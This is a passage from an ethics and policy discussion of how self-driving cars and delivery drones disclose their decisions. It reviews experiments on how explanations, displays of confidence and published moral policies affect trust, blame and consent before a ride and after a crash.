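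Investigators can use the same kind of behavioural test to study causes without trusting an explanation. If the car has stored its sensor data and the exact version of its software, they can rerun the moments before a crash in simulation, changing one thing at a time. If the car no longer crosses the line when they remove the cyclist's delay from its calculation, the delay mattered. If it crosses whether or not an oncoming vehicle is present, that vehicle did not affect its decision. The method works for both rulebooks and neural networks, but the simulation must predict how other people would have reacted to the car's changed behaviour.

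Companies may object that inspection exposes trade secrets, but this objection is weaker against regulators and investigators than against publication, because officials can examine software in confidence. Full publication is also a security risk, since someone who knew exactly how much clear road a car needs before it pulls out could trap it. Winfield and colleagues accept that transparency conflicts with security and privacy, which is one reason their standard treats different audiences separately. But a company cannot reasonably keep the moral trade-off itself secret. The public can learn that a car leaves cyclists 1.5 metres of space, and who bears the remaining risk, without seeing any code.

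Cost is a better objection for small developers, who would have to write the case, keep the logs and support outside investigators. Winfield and colleagues point out that transparency adds cost and that developers must design it in. Logging adds little cost for a planner with explicit priorities, because the scores already exist, but it may be very expensive for an end-to-end neural network. Winfield and Jirotka suggest that developers could avoid the problem by not using neural networks, though even the hybrid that Gros and colleagues recommend needs them for perception.

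If a rule required explanations only from manufacturers whose vehicles use explicit moral reasoning, companies would have a motive to build vehicles without it. A regulator could avoid this by asking every manufacturer the same questions, such as how much risk the car will impose on an oncoming driver to spare a cyclist. A manufacturer whose car follows a rulebook could answer with the ranking of its rules and a log of their use, while one whose car relies on a neural network would need many more tests to support its answer.

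## How disclosure changes trust and blame

An investigator may be able to read a vehicle's log, but passengers and pedestrians usually see only what the vehicle does. Companies could tell them more. Researchers have measured several reactions to such disclosure, and whether it helps depends partly on which reaction one cares about.

Trust is a willingness to depend on a vehicle without being able to check or control everything it does. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the vehicle is, so a warning that lowers people's trust in a faulty car improves calibration. Acceptance can mean being willing to use a vehicle or finding one of its actions morally acceptable. Blame is a judgement that someone or something is at fault for a bad result. These reactions can change separately. For example, a passenger may blame a driverless taxi for a crash and still take another one home because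 driving themselves seems more dangerous.

The purpose of disclosure also depends on its timing. Before a ride, information can help someone decide whether to get in. During a manoeuvre, it can help a passenger understand why the car is braking or a pedestrian decide whether to cross, but neither has long to take it in. After an injury, it can help the people affected understand what happened and hold someone responsible.

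### Explanations in ordinary driving

A short explanation seems to make passengers feel slightly safer. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, showed 270 people videos of a simulated ride. Each person saw one situation (following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking in an emergency) with three styles of announcement. One only stated what the car was doing, the "rational" one added the reason in neutral language, and the "affective" one gave the same reason in soothing, sympathetic words.

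On five-point scales, the rational explanation lowered perceived risk by 0.25 and the affective one by 0.34, compared with no explanation. Trust rose slightly. The paper's statistics imply that the style of explanation accounts for about 2% of the variation in trust. Acceptance, measured as the intention to use such a car, did not change detectably.

The statistical test treated each person's three ratings as if they came from three different people. Every participant compared all three styles, so this error probably makes the effect of style look weaker than it was. Different people saw each of the three situations, so the error makes the differences between situations look more certain than they are. That weakens the finding that people were more satisfied with explanations of emergency braking than of following a vehicle.

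The affective explanation produced more positive emotions than the rational one, although it contained no more information and the ride was no safer. This makes people's trust better calibrated only if they had overestimated the danger, which the study did not test. A company that designed its messages to maximise trust would have a reason to make its cars sound kinder, regardless of how well they drove.

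Explanations can also be wrong. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) points out that passengers can judge a car's explanation more easily than a medical diagnosis, because most people know something about driving. If a car announces that it is braking for a pedestrian and the road is plainly empty, its passengers have good reason to trust it less.

Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, studied how more information affects what people would do in a self-driving car. They showed 206 licensed drivers pictures of the car's dashboard with either a minimal or a detailed display. In one story, another vehicle cut in dangerously on a highway. In the other, the car slowed down on an empty street for no visible reason, and then a school came into view. At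 each stage, participants chose between actions that ranged from letting the car drive to taking over, which is a measure closer to reliance than to stated trust.

The amount of information made no significant difference in either story. When the other vehicle cut in, 34% of the drivers who had been relaxed took over with the detailed display, compared with 20% with the minimal one. Among drivers who were already alert, fewer took over with the detailed display (33%) than with the minimal one (52%). These differences may be due to chance, and choosing an answer beside a picture is weak evidence of what someone would do in a car that has just braked.

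More frequent messages do not necessarily raise trust either. In *When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), 41 people took car rides in virtual reality. On some rides, the car spoke at every event, such as a pedestrian crossing or a slight delay. On others, it spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how much the event mattered and what the passenger was doing.

| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Speaks at every event | Speaks selectively |
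|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Appropriateness of the communication | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 |

The last row shows trust in the car's choice of when to speak, not in its driving. Participants also rated the system's overall trustworthiness after each set of rides, and these ratings did not differ significantly either (4.66 against 5.08). Small differences in the ratings may mean little, because participants found the message about an approaching emergency vehicle slightly more interrupting in the selective version, even though both versions gave the same message at the same moment.

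When a pedestrian crossed and the car said nothing, some passengers wondered whether it had noticed her. One said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". People who already trusted automated vehicles rated the selective version much more favourably than people who did not. Silence therefore suits passengers who already trust the car but deprives doubtful passengers of information they could have used to check it.

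### Showing pedestrians how confident the car is

A car can also disclose how sure it is. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, tested this with 26 people aged 18 to 34, who crossed a virtual street on foot at night as a driverless car approached. In two conditions, a screen on the front of the car displayed "Pedestrian Detected" and a confidence level of 90% or 20%. In the other two, the car showed no percentage and expressed its confidence through its braking. It slowed down, sped up again and then stopped, more abruptly when its confidence was low.

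Participants trusted the car less when its confidence was low, and they trusted it more when it displayed a figure than when it braked unevenly. Both effects were large, accounting for 31% and 36% of the variation in trust after allowing for other factors. Perceived safety followed the same pattern.

The interview answers were more mixed. Twelve people said they would trust a car more if it communicated its uncertainty, and one of them took this as a sign of the system's honesty. Eight said it would lower their trust, and two of these doubted that a self-driving car should make mistakes at all. Four would trust the car more only if the figure was high.

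These answers are compatible with the ratings, because someone can approve of a car that admits uncertainty and still trust it less when it displays 20% rather than 90%. But Luo and colleagues did not test a car that gave no sign of its confidence, so the experiment cannot show whether disclosure itself raises or lowers trust. The comparison with uneven braking does not answer this either, since people may have disliked the car for speeding up towards them.

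One participant said they would cross at 90% and wait at 20%. This would be calibrated trust if the percentage predicted the car's behavior, but the car stopped every time in the experiment. It also projected a green zebra crossing onto the road in every condition, so at 20% people saw a signal to cross alongside a figure indicating serious doubt. Four people mistook the percentage for the battery level.

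If a car detects what might be a person, it could leave the green crossing off until it has stopped. This may be better than showing a percentage, because the pedestrian could respond to the signal without having to interpret a number in the dark.

### Disclosing a moral choice

In ordinary driving, people usually learn from an explanation that the car has detected something and is responding sensibly. In a dilemma, they may learn that the car has decided to put someone in danger, and their reactions then depend partly on whether they agree with the decision.

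Chen, Zu and Song (2023), in *Research on the influence and mechanism of human–vehicle moral matching on trust*, compared utilitarian and deontological people and cars in an experiment with 200 participants. Utilitarians trusted autonomous vehicles more than deontologists did. Pairing a utilitarian person with a deontological car had a more positive effect on trust than pairing a person and a car with the same morality. Chen and colleagues attribute this to self-interest, in line with the social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues described.

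Publishing a car's moral policy might raise trust more among some people than others. This trust would not necessarily match the car's reliability, because a passenger can like a policy for protecting her without learning how well the car detects pedestrians.

*The Effects of Automation Transparency and Ethical Outcomes on User Trust* (Hatfield, 2018), a master's thesis in psychology, tested disclosure more directly. Participants read about a car that made either a utilitarian or a non-utilitarian decision in a moral dilemma. In some versions, the car gave information about its decision beforehand. Hatfield expected this information to increase both trust and blame.

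Neither the information nor the kind of decision affected trust on its own, but the combination did. When the car gave no information, trust was highest of all after a non-utilitarian decision and lowest of all after a utilitarian one. When it gave information, both averages fell in between. Disclosure therefore seems to have raised trust in the utilitarian car and lowered it in the non-utilitarian one.

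One possible explanation is that people interpret unexplained actions generously or harshly depending on what they look like. If a car stays on course and hits the people ahead, they may assume it had no alternative until it reveals that it considered one. They may also mistake a sudden swerve into a bystander for a malfunction until they learn that the car was trying to save several others. Hatfield also attributes the results to the difference between active and passive harm, but concludes that this kind of information may be inappropriate when the car actively harms someone. The order of the averages does not obviously support that advice.

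Neither the information nor the decision detectably changed blame. This is only weak evidence that disclosure never affects blame, and the surprising pattern in trust needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to design a car. Participants found a utilitarian decision more acceptable from a car than from a human, but made no such distinction for non-utilitarian decisions.

In two virtual-reality studies from 2018, people rode in a simulated self-driving car that had to hit a pedestrian on one side of a zebra crossing or the other. The car chose based on the pedestrians' occupation, body size and gender, much as visitors to the Moral Machine could. The first study compared the car with a human driver, and the second added an explanation of how the car decided.

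Participants saw the car as less morally blameworthy and less human-like than the human driver. The explanation helped them understand the decision, but it made the car seem even less human-like and its action less intentional. Many were distressed that the car judged people by their social value, and most said they would prefer a random choice.

Their distress is a reason to favour disclosure. The car was applying a rule that German and EU law now forbid, and knowing about the rule let people object to it. The drop in perceived intention is more ambiguous. It may be accurate, since a planner that ranks pedestrians by occupation has no malice towards any of them. But somebody wrote the rule on purpose, and an explanation that mentions only the software could leave people thinking that nobody intended the result.

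### Blame for breaking a traffic rule, and for keeping it

*Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on blame in a more ordinary setting, where a car crosses a solid line in the road for a good reason. The lead researchers work at Cardiff University, and the participants were UK residents recruited online.

Each participant read nine short stories about a vehicle that met an obstacle, such as a slow cyclist, an ambulance or a pedestrian who stepped into the road. Half the participants were told that a fully autonomous system was driving, and half that a professional driver was. Both had an "impeccable safety record". In the first experiment, the vehicle crossed a broken white line, which British law allows when it is safe. In the second, it illegally crossed a double solid line. In the third, it braked or waited instead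 of crossing a double solid line.

In the first two experiments, the story ended in either a collision with minor injuries or a near miss, depending on something outside the vehicle's control, such as a car reversing out of a driveway. The third experiment had more varied outcomes, and some of the bad ones were only traffic jams. Participants then rated blame and trust from 0 to 10. The blame figures in the table combine cars and human drivers, while the trust figures combine good and bad outcomes.

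| Experiment | Blame after a bad outcome | Blame after a better outcome | Trust in the car | Trust in the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses a broken line (129 people) | 3.92 | 2.15 | 5.17 | 7.29 |
| Crosses a solid line (152 people) | 5.49 | 2.90 | 3.94 | 6.17 |
| Stays behind a solid line (171 people) | 3.54 | 1.52 | 5.60 | 7.40 |

Participants blamed the autonomous car more than the human driver, both for crossing a solid line (4.54 against 3.86) and for staying behind one. When crossing was legal, they blamed the car more only in emergencies, such as when a pedestrian stepped out, and not in calmer situations, such as passing a cyclist. These differences were small. In the two solid-line experiments, whether a human or the car was driving accounted for 3% to 4% of the variation in blame, while the outcome accounted for 30% to 34%.

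Zhang and colleagues suggest that people expect a machine to react faster than a person in an emergency, and to obey the law even then. The second expectation would explain the extra blame for crossing a solid line, but not the extra blame for refusing to cross. The researchers did not measure these expectations directly. In a further experiment, researchers could tell half the participants in advance when the car may cross a solid line. If surprise causes the extra blame, these participants should blame the car less than the others do.

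The large effect of the outcome looks unfair, since the vehicle could not have known about the reversing car. Zhang and colleagues call it outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew. But after every collision, participants also read how things could have gone better if the vehicle had stayed in its lane, and after every near miss, how things could have gone worse. Some of the extra blame may therefore come from knowing that a better option existed.

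Participants trusted the car about two points less than the human driver in every experiment, even where they blamed the two about equally. Their trust in the specific car, unlike their blame, was closely related to the opinion of self-driving cars they held before reading anything. A good explanation after a crash might therefore reduce the blame on the car without making sceptics any more willing to ride in it.

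The stories also changed participants' opinions of self-driving cars in general. When a car crossed a broken line and narrowly avoided a crash, participants trusted the technology more. When it crossed a solid line and crashed, they became less likely to say they would use a self-driving car. They reacted the same way when a car refused to cross and the outcome was bad, so companies cannot prevent this reaction by making their cars obey every rule.

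The experiments did not vary disclosure, so they measure how people judge a car's action when nobody has explained it. Cars and human drivers can be compared fairly only within each experiment. People may have assigned less blame for staying behind the line because those stories had milder outcomes, so the difference is weak evidence that the public wants cars to obey the line.

### What experts say about opacity

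The experts who disagreed about whom a car should protect also described, in their own words, whether they accepted machines making such decisions at all. *‘That’s just weird’* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2025) reports these views, from interviews with 46 specialists in 2022 and 2023.

Six experts who opposed letting cars make life-and-death decisions were concerned about opacity. One said it would be hard to find out whether a decision came from an ethics committee, a programmer or someone else. Others would accept or even prefer a machine's decision if it was transparent. One of them wanted to be able to follow why the car had made its decision, while another wanted to know in advance how it would act. A good log could satisfy the first but would not tell the second what to expect before the ride.

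Sixteen experts said that outside factors determine a car's decision, and many of them named its designers or programmers. On this view, a complete explanation must name the people who set the car's priorities as well as explain why the software selected a trajectory. Naming those people would also address the risk that an explanation makes a harmful decision look unintended.

These opinions come from people who build, study or regulate vehicles, so they are weak evidence of what the public would accept. Their worries still matter, because several of these experts would have to trace such decisions themselves.

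### Drones

Much less of this evidence concerns drones. The survey in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) covers two systems, one of which is a search-and-rescue drone. BDI (belief, desire and intention) agents are programs that select plans based on stored information and goals. Participants rated their trust in each system and chose between a full explanation of its action and a contrastive one, which explains why it did one thing instead of another. Tanevska and colleagues' project also covers drones, but their experiment tested only car drivers.

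The results for cars may not apply to delivery drones. A delivery drone has no passenger to reassure, and the people below it may never have dealt with the company that flies it. The closest comparison is with the pedestrians in Luo and colleagues' study, who also had to react to a vehicle they had not chosen. But those pedestrians could see the car and decide when to cross, whereas a person in a garden may not notice a drone until it is coming down.

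In an experiment on the falling drone, researchers could tell residents its landing priorities before an accident, after one, or not at all. They would need to measure whether residents accepted future flights and whom they blamed, because trust in the drone matters less to people who never meant to use it.

### What people are owed before a ride

A company might argue that it should not disclose its cars' priorities if doing so would frighten people away. The argument has some force when self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people would ride in them, but 5% decide to drive themselves because of the disclosure. If the yearly risk of a serious crash is 1 in 1,000 for a driver and 1 in 2,000 for a rider, disclosure causes 25 extra serious crashes a year.

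But the 950,000 people who still ride will have 475 serious crashes a year. If public scrutiny led the company to prevent just over 5% of these, disclosure would save as many people as it harmed. A consequentialist would need to know how many riders disclosure deters and how much it improves the cars. Jin and colleagues found no detectable change in people's intention to use a car when it explained ordinary manoeuvres. An announcement that the car may endanger its passengers could have a much larger effect.

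There is also a deontological argument for disclosure, which does not depend on these numbers. People are entitled to decide which risks to take with their own lives. If a company hides a relevant fact to keep them riding, it makes that decision for them, even if riding is the safer choice. The company can warn people that driving themselves is more dangerous, but it should not deceive them into riding.

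To consent, a passenger needs the facts that could reasonably change her mind, such as whether the car would put her in more danger to protect someone outside it and when it may break a traffic rule. She doesn't need to read the planner's cost function. She needs these facts before she books, because if the car explains its policy only while it is crossing a solid line, she can no longer refuse. The company should also put the risk in context, for instance by comparing its cars' crashes with human drivers'.

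People outside the vehicle cannot give this kind of consent, but publishing the information on a website or through a local authority would let them object without distracting anyone in traffic. For a drone route, this information would include where the aircraft flies and what it avoids when it has to land. Fifteen of Luo and colleagues' 26 participants thought it beneficial for cars to communicate uncertainty to pedestrians, and four of them said that pedestrians have a right to know. Eight thought it unnecessary, and some of them worried about overload or alarm. Those objections concern a display in the street and are much weaker against a public document.

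### Overload in emergencies

In the obstacle case, the car should act first and explain once it has stopped. The car hits the obstacle less than a second after the obstacle appears, which leaves time for only two or three spoken words, and the passenger can do nothing useful with them. Explaining the car's duty to the oncoming driver would only add to the passenger's confusion.

A drone with half a minute of controlled descent has more time, but the people below first need a warning. A loud signal that shows where the drone is heading could get someone out of a garden. An explanation of why the drone chose that garden can come after everyone is safe.

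Hamid and colleagues' results support short, selective messages in less urgent situations. When an ambulance approaches from behind, a passenger may worry that the car has not detected it, and a brief acknowledgement would reassure them. But the researchers did not test situations where a collision was imminent. Some of the people they interviewed also wanted confirmation more often than others, so passengers should be able to choose how much information the car gives them during ordinary driving.

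A company may delay or shorten an explanation to avoid overloading a passenger, but it should not withhold the explanation altogether. A passenger who was too frightened to listen during the manoeuvre can read it an hour later.

### Pedestrians who exploit a known policy

If people know that a self-driving car always brakes for pedestrians, some may step out in front of it to save time. The frequent stops would delay passengers and could cause rear-end collisions. A company might therefore prefer to keep the policy vague so that pedestrians stay cautious.

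Secrecy would not protect the policy from exploitation for long, because anyone who regularly walks past the cars can learn how they behave by watching them. People who want to exploit the policy have the strongest motive to find out, while a visitor or an anxious older person may remain uncertain. Secrecy would also work only if people believed that the car might hit them. A company that deliberately kept people afraid would be threatening them to keep its cars on schedule.

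Disclosing a car's limits along with its policy may do more to discourage exploitation. A car that always tries to brake will still hit someone who steps out too close to it, as in the obstacle case, and it may fail to detect a person in the dark. Pedestrians who are told this would know that the car will try to stop but may fail. One of Luo and colleagues' participants felt insecure about crossing even at 95% confidence, which suggests that knowing a car's limits makes at least some people more careful.

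The exact gap at which a car gives way should still stay confidential, like other details that someone could use to trap it. Luo and colleagues note that the effects of repeated exposure remain unexplored, so the caution people show when they first meet a car may not last for months. If pedestrians commonly exploit the cars, the authorities can enforce the rules on crossing the road. Making the cars more dangerous to pedestrians would punish a minor offence with a risk of death and endanger people who stepped out by mistake.

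### What people are owed after someone is hurt

After a crash, the injured person has a stronger claim to an explanation than the passenger had before it. She needs to know what the car detected, which options it rejected and who set the priorities it followed, because she may otherwise be unable to show that anyone was at fault. The company owes her this information even if it increases the blame on its car. If the explanation reveals a bad policy, people ought to blame those who chose it, so disclosure should not simply minimise blame.

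An explanation of a self-driving car's actions should put accuracy before comfort. Reassurance may help a nervous passenger during ordinary braking, but after an injury it could make people more willing to accept a poor decision. If the car relies on a language model, the model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the action, so the company should hand over the recorded data and test results along with the model's account.

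Cardiff's results suggest being careful about the order in which people learn the facts. A log of rejected trajectories may show that another option would have avoided the crash, which can make a reasonable decision look reckless. Suppose the car crossed a line to pass a cyclist after estimating a 1% chance that a parked vehicle would pull out, and the vehicle did. Reviewers could judge the decision from the record up to the moment the car crossed, before learning how it ended. They might still conclude that 1% was too much risk to impose on other people to save a few seconds.
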